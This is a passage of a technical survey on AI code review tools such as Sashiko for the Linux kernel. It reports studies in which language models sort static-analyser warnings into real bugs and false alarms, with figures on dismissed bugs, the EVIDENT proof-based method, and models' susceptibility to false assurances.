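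Gushchin did not think developers should have to answer every comment either, partly because Sashiko's output can change each time it runs on the same patch. He suggested requiring answers only to critical and severe findings. He also argued that many reports describe real problems that aren't worth anyone's time, and that what counts as a problem varies between parts of the kernel and is hard to work out from the code. He proposed that each group of maintainers write its expectations into Sashiko's instructions.

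Even correct bug reports can irritate developers. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* classified findings by matching phrases in the text and found that about 9% concerned older bugs that the patch had not introduced. These were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average. The developer of a patch may then have to deal with someone else's bug. PROBE's agents also reported many real bugs that maintainers had not made a priority.

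Missing context caused other complaints. In June, a developer found that Sashiko's comments on their 37-patch series, *mm/virtio: skip redundant zeroing of host-zeroed pages* (2026), were mostly wrong because it did not take later patches into account. For example, it reported a missing optimisation that a later patch added. Some comments also objected to choices that the patch description explained.

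Developers who commented on the LWN article disagreed about how much harm false alarms do. In *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) said that most developers he had talked to found Sashiko's rate of false alarms acceptable, and that it had pointed out six things worth changing in one of his recent patch series. He compared its false alarms to the questions that human reviewers ask. In the same thread, pm215 replied that answering a person's mistaken question teaches that person something, whereas a tool's false alarms are "pure loss". Another commenter worried that developers might act on a convincing false alarm and introduce a new bug, so a reviewer that finds half the bugs could still make the code worse. Paf thought this rare, having never seen Sashiko state firmly that something was a bug and be wrong, though its hedged comments were weaker. Farrag's tests give the worry some support,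 since needless fixes often broke working programs.

Neither side had a measured false-alarm rate. In the thread *Introduce Sashiko* (2026), a message announcing the tool included a request for better benchmarks, especially for false positives, and a suggestion that a vetted set of flawless changes would help. PROBE shows how much work building such a set would take, because the absence of a reported bug is weak evidence that a change is flawless.

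The developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, tried out Sashiko by first sending its reviews only to the author of a patch and the maintainer. By May they were satisfied that the rate of false alarms was low enough, according to an email in the thread *Stop false review statements* (2026). In July, Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, reported that Torvalds, who created Linux, had defended AI as a useful tool after a dispute about Sashiko.

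## Models asked to dismiss false alarms

Kernel developers had to refute Sashiko's false alarms themselves. Some companies now give a similar job to language models, which sort the warnings of older bug-finding programs into real bugs and false alarms. A model that dismisses a real bug hides it from the people who would have fixed it, which is worse than wasting their time with a false alarm.

### Why conventional tools warn so often

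The older programs are static analysers, which examine code without running it. An analyser can't try every input, so it estimates which values each variable could have and warns wherever one of them would cause an error, such as a crash. Where it can't follow the code, it assumes that more could happen than really can. For `boxes_needed`, it might warn that `per_box` could be zero, even if every caller passes 10. *VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web server nginx, which copies a label from a fixed table into a space of 2,048 bytes. The longest label is six bytes, but the analyser Infer assumed a label could be any length and warned that the copy might overflow.

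Like a compiler, such a tool would not normally notice that `blue_boxes` divides `red`, because its warnings mostly concern code that is wrong whatever the programmer intended. A model that judges these warnings therefore depends less on a specification and more on the rest of the program, such as a function's callers.

### 433 warnings at Tencent

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 433 warnings about the advertising software of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The warnings came from Tencent's own analyser and concerned three kinds of error: using an empty address (a null pointer), going beyond the end of an array, and dividing by zero. Two rounds of human review found 105 real bugs and 328 false alarms, so 76% of the warnings were false. The share was above 90% before the researchers removed many warnings with incomplete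 code. Five developers and reviewers told them that one round of checking takes about ten minutes per warning. A second person rechecks every dismissed warning, so a false alarm takes about 20 minutes.

The researchers gave the warnings to four models, first with a plain question and then with more elaborate methods. The best of these methods, LLM4PFA, uses program analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for a bad value to travel from its origin to the place where it does harm. A model then judges whether the conditions can all be true at once. If they can't, the method dismisses the warning.

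| Model | False alarms dismissed, plain question | Real bugs dismissed, plain question | False alarms dismissed, LLM4PFA | Real bugs dismissed, LLM4PFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 34% | 98% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 17% | 94% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52% | 38% | 98% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 16% | 95% | 14% |

With the plain question, the models could barely tell real bugs from false alarms. With LLM4PFA, all four models dismissed far more false alarms and fewer real bugs than with the plain question, so the method didn't just make them more likely to dismiss warnings. They still wrongly dismissed between 13 and 26 of the 105 real bugs. Du and colleagues say companies expect 90% recall, which no model reached with LLM4PFA. They suggest using the method to replace one round of human review.

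With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA dismissed about 308 false alarms, which would save about 100 hours of checking at 20 minutes per alarm. It also dismissed about 13 real bugs, so the company would save roughly eight hours of reviewers' time for each bug it lost. As with OpenAI's code reviewer, whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed bug would do.

The researchers could not publish the real bugs that were wrongly dismissed, for confidentiality reasons, but they describe the hard cases. Most methods did best on division by zero and worst on null pointers, where the answer often depended on complicated conditions. The warnings that every method misjudged were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditional statements. The models lost track of variables over many steps and misread unusual pointer operations and deeply nested data structures. The results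 may overstate how well the methods work, because Tencent's analyser mostly raises warnings that involve only short pieces of code.

Accuracy is a poor measure in such a test. LineVul, an older trained detector, was 76% accurate even though it dismissed all 433 warnings, including every real bug. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies with even more unbalanced test sets. In one study, two experts examined 50 warnings from real projects and confirmed 43 false alarms, of which the system dismissed 37. The experts confirmed no real bugs, so the test could not show whether the system would also dismiss real bugs.

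### A proof instead of a verdict

Confirming a bug takes only one run of the program that goes wrong, but dismissing a warning means ruling out every such run. A model can write a plausible explanation of why an error is impossible without proving that it is. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, therefore built EVIDENT, in which the model prepares the evidence and a static analyser decides whether to dismiss the warning.

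Their main example is a bug in an Android sound driver, simplified here:

```c
int items[16];
if (control->value[0] > 16)    /* value[0] is a 64-bit number */
    return -EINVAL;            /* reject the request */
int n = control->value[0];     /* n keeps only the lowest 32 bits */
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = control->value[i];
```

An analyser warned that the loop might write beyond the end of `items`. The warning is correct, although it looks false because the second line rejects any number above 16. The user controls `value[0]` and can make it negative. For example, −4,294,967,279 passes the check, but its lowest 32 bits are 17, so the loop writes to `items[16]`, one place past the end. A model-based filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug.

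EVIDENT handles a warning in four steps:

1. The original analyser reports where the untrusted value enters, which steps it passes through and where the error might happen.
2. A model reads the surrounding code and writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the necessary objects and calls the driver. It must let every numeric input range over all the values of its type.
3. Automatic checks look for mistakes in the harness that could hide a bug. If a check fails, the model revises the harness.
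4. Frama-C/Eva, a static analyser, examines the harness. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva shows that the reported error can't occur there. Otherwise it keeps the warning for a person to check.

Eva is sound, meaning its estimate of a variable's possible values includes every value the variable can have. The middle column below shows, in effect, its analysis of the audio driver. The last column shows what would follow if `value[0]` were a 32-bit number.

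| Point in the code | `value[0]` has 64 bits (the real code) | `value[0]` has 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Any 64-bit number | Any 32-bit number |
| After the check | 16 or less | 16 or less |
| `n` | Any 32-bit number | 16 or less |
| Largest possible `i` | 2,147,483,646 | 15 |
| Result | Error possible, so EVIDENT keeps the warning | Error impossible, so EVIDENT dismisses it |

A model that reads the same lines can stop at the check and conclude that the loop is safe. The analyser can't skip the conversion, because it has to track the full range of values through each line. If its estimate is too broad, it reports an error that can't happen, and a person has to review one more false alarm. The broad estimate doesn't make it miss bugs.

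### What the proof saved and what it cost

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with two methods in which the model decides: Codex, which could search the whole kernel source, and BugLens, which leads a model through a structured review of each warning. All the results below are for GPT-5.5, and the last column is calculated.

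| Method | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Warnings left to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 58 |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 | 66 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 59 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 98 |

EVIDENT was the least accurate of the four, at 71.0% against 73.0% to 76.5% for the others, because accuracy weights a dismissed bug and a kept false alarm equally. Compared with BugLens, it left 39 more warnings to check but kept 14 more real bugs. At Tencent's 20 minutes per warning, that would be about an hour of checking for each extra bug kept.

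EVIDENT also dismissed no real bugs with three other models. The weakest, GPT-5.4 mini, dismissed 78 false alarms and often failed to produce a usable harness, which left 47 warnings unresolved. EVIDENT keeps unresolved warnings, so the weaker model saved less work but lost no bugs. When GPT-5.4 mini made the decisions in BugLens, it dismissed only 28 false alarms but also dismissed four real bugs.

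### Where a proof can go wrong

Eva's proof is about the harness, not the original driver. Suppose the model writes a harness in which `value[0]` lies between 0 and 16, a sensible range for normal use. Eva will correctly prove that no error can occur in that harness, and EVIDENT would dismiss a real bug. The automatic checks look for three mistakes of this kind:

- The harness narrows an input before it calls the driver. In one case, the model had added its own range check, which removed the very values that could cause the error.
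- The analysis never reaches the line named in the warning. One harness built an object with the wrong layout, so Eva stopped at an earlier invalid read and had nothing to report about the line in question.
- The harness skips a step that the value should pass through. In one case, the model left out a function that the driver was supposed to call, and the code took a different route to the same line.

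The researchers removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered.

| Version, with GPT-5.5 | False alarms dismissed | Real bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the input values, no checks | 116 | 9 |
| Inputs cover their full range, no checks | 99 | 1 |
| Full ranges and checks, but the model decides after seeing Eva's result | 98 | 4 |
| Complete system | 102 | 0 |

Most of the protection came from the full input ranges, because eight of the nine bugs lost in the first version were missed when the model chose too narrow a range. The third version shows that the model can still reach a wrong verdict when it has a proof. Eva had flagged the four bugs, but GPT-5.5 dismissed its alarms, in three cases because it reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers.

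No bugs were lost, but the test had only 40, so the true rate of loss could still be as high as about 7%. The evidence is also limited because all but one of the 40 came from a single detector, and the researchers had developed the three checks on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, though with a different model. A harness mistake that none of the checks covers could still hide a bug.

EVIDENT also kept 58 false alarms. In 22, Eva's analysis was not precise enough to show that existing checks made the code safe. In 21, the system used a simplified stand-in for a called function, which left out a limit that the real function enforces. In nine more, the system's analysis left out a check that the caller performs, so the missing context that makes models flag correct functions also limits proofs.

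The method works only for errors that an analyser can recognise, such as a write beyond the end of an array. Eva could in principle prove that a C version of `boxes_needed` never divides by zero, but it could not prove that `blue_boxes` should divide `blue` unless somebody first wrote that rule in a form the analyser can check. The method therefore misses most variable and function misuses.

VulnSAGE, built by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, leaves more of the decision to the model. The model may conclude, for example, that a helper function has already set a variable reported as unset. It must then cite the facts behind this conclusion, such as which object the program passes to the helper, and program analysis verifies them. In tests on 187 warnings, VulnSAGE rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real bugs. It rejected a larger share of false alarms than EVIDENT did, though on different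 warnings. Without the verification, it accepted 14 false alarms as bugs instead of four in one collection, and missed three bugs instead of one in another. The analysis checks only the cited facts, so the model can still draw a wrong conclusion from them.

### Asking several times

A cheaper safeguard is to ask the model about each warning several times and check whether its verdicts agree. *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques* (Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and a second one, in which the model also compared the reasoning of the separate runs before choosing a verdict. With these methods, three mid-sized models (o4-mini and two versions of gpt-oss) kept at least 98% of the real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8% of the false alarms on each of three test collections. At those rates, if 90 of 100 warnings were false, as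 at Tencent, a person would have to check only about 15 warnings, and about ten of them would be real bugs.

These are the best figures of any study in this section, but the tests were probably easier. One collection, Juliet, consists of artificial examples, and o4-mini could often identify a Juliet program even after the researchers had disguised it. They therefore base their main claim on FormAI, for which they judged the warnings themselves and never published the answers. In a few cases, the model's explanation convinced them that their judgement had been wrong.

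Requiring several runs to agree before dismissing an alarm helps only if the runs make different mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly dismisses a real bug 20% of the time. If each run errs independently, three runs all dismiss the same bug only 0.8% of the time. But if one bug in five misleads the model every time, three runs dismiss 20% of the bugs, just as one run does. The check in the sound driver could easily mislead the model every time.

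Evidence from real code suggests that models often repeat their mistakes. Li, Zhou and colleagues ran every method three times and took the majority verdict, but Codex still dismissed 18 of 40 bugs. Requiring all three runs to agree before dismissing a warning might have kept Codex from dismissing some of them. Deshapriya and colleagues labelled warnings about Java code by hand so that the models could not have seen the answers. In most cases, neither repeated answers nor debates between models helped. The best models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall in recognising false alarms, ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 depending on the collection. Many of those warnings concerned style rules, such as a missing comment, where teams may disagree about what counts as a violation.

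Klieber and colleagues also asked a model to write a program that triggers the reported error. A validity check rejected every program written for a false alarm, so a program that passed was strong evidence of a real bug. This method complements EVIDENT's proofs because it can confirm warnings, though a failed attempt doesn't show that a warning is false.

### Biased towards "buggy" or towards the question

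Many models in the earlier cases flagged most of the correct code they were given. They may have a fixed tendency to answer "buggy", or the wording of the question may prompt that answer. If the wording is the cause, a model asked to dismiss false alarms should make the opposite mistake and dismiss warnings about real bugs.

When GPT-5.5 was given isolated functions and asked about vulnerabilities, it flagged about 94% of the vulnerable ones and most of the fixed ones. When it ran as Codex and was asked whether a reported error could really occur, it dismissed 78% of the false alarms and 45% of the real bugs. A fixed tendency to answer "buggy" can't explain those dismissals. But the two tests also used different code, and Codex could look up the rest of the program, so the different question may not have caused the whole change.

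The Tencent results suggest the opposite. With the plain question, the four models kept between 48% and 74% of the false alarms they were supposed to dismiss. An attached warning may itself suggest that the code is buggy.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, separated these influences by changing only the notes that came with the code and the question. They took pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions and added notes in the style of a static analyser, some true and some false. The false notes described a missing check as present in a vulnerable function, or described a check as missing from a fixed function that had it.

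Seven models that the researchers had not used to develop the test moved an average of 11 points towards false assurances and six points away from false warnings, relative to their answers with true notes about the same operations. A model that simply followed its instructions and evidence would move equally far towards both kinds of false note. False assurances significantly lowered the share of vulnerable functions that four of the seven models found, by 13 to 19 points. No false warning significantly lowered the accuracy of any of the 11 model configurations in the study.

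Liu and Gao's explanation is that a warning about a missing check makes the model look for the check, whereas an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking. Deepseek-chat's answers fit this explanation. It disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances, so it could recognise most false assurances but usually did not check them unless asked.

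The test does not support a general bias towards "buggy" either. Half of the functions were vulnerable. Without any notes, deepseek-chat called 36% of all the functions vulnerable, while a related model that reasons before answering called 69% vulnerable. The notes then changed these rates, but neither kind of false note had much effect on Kimi K2.6, because it flagged so many functions.

The same habit could explain why models dismiss real bugs when they sort warnings. A warning prompts the model to look for a reason the code is safe. In the sound driver, it would find the check for numbers above 16, which wrongly suggests the code is safe, and stop looking.

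Telling the model to be careful does not reliably help. When Liu and Gao rephrased the assurances as claims to verify, the share of vulnerable functions found despite false assurances rose from 64% to 82% in their first set. On new functions, the gain shrank to eight percentage points and could have been due to chance. Checking each claim in a separate request and then showing the model which claims had failed worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's share from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.
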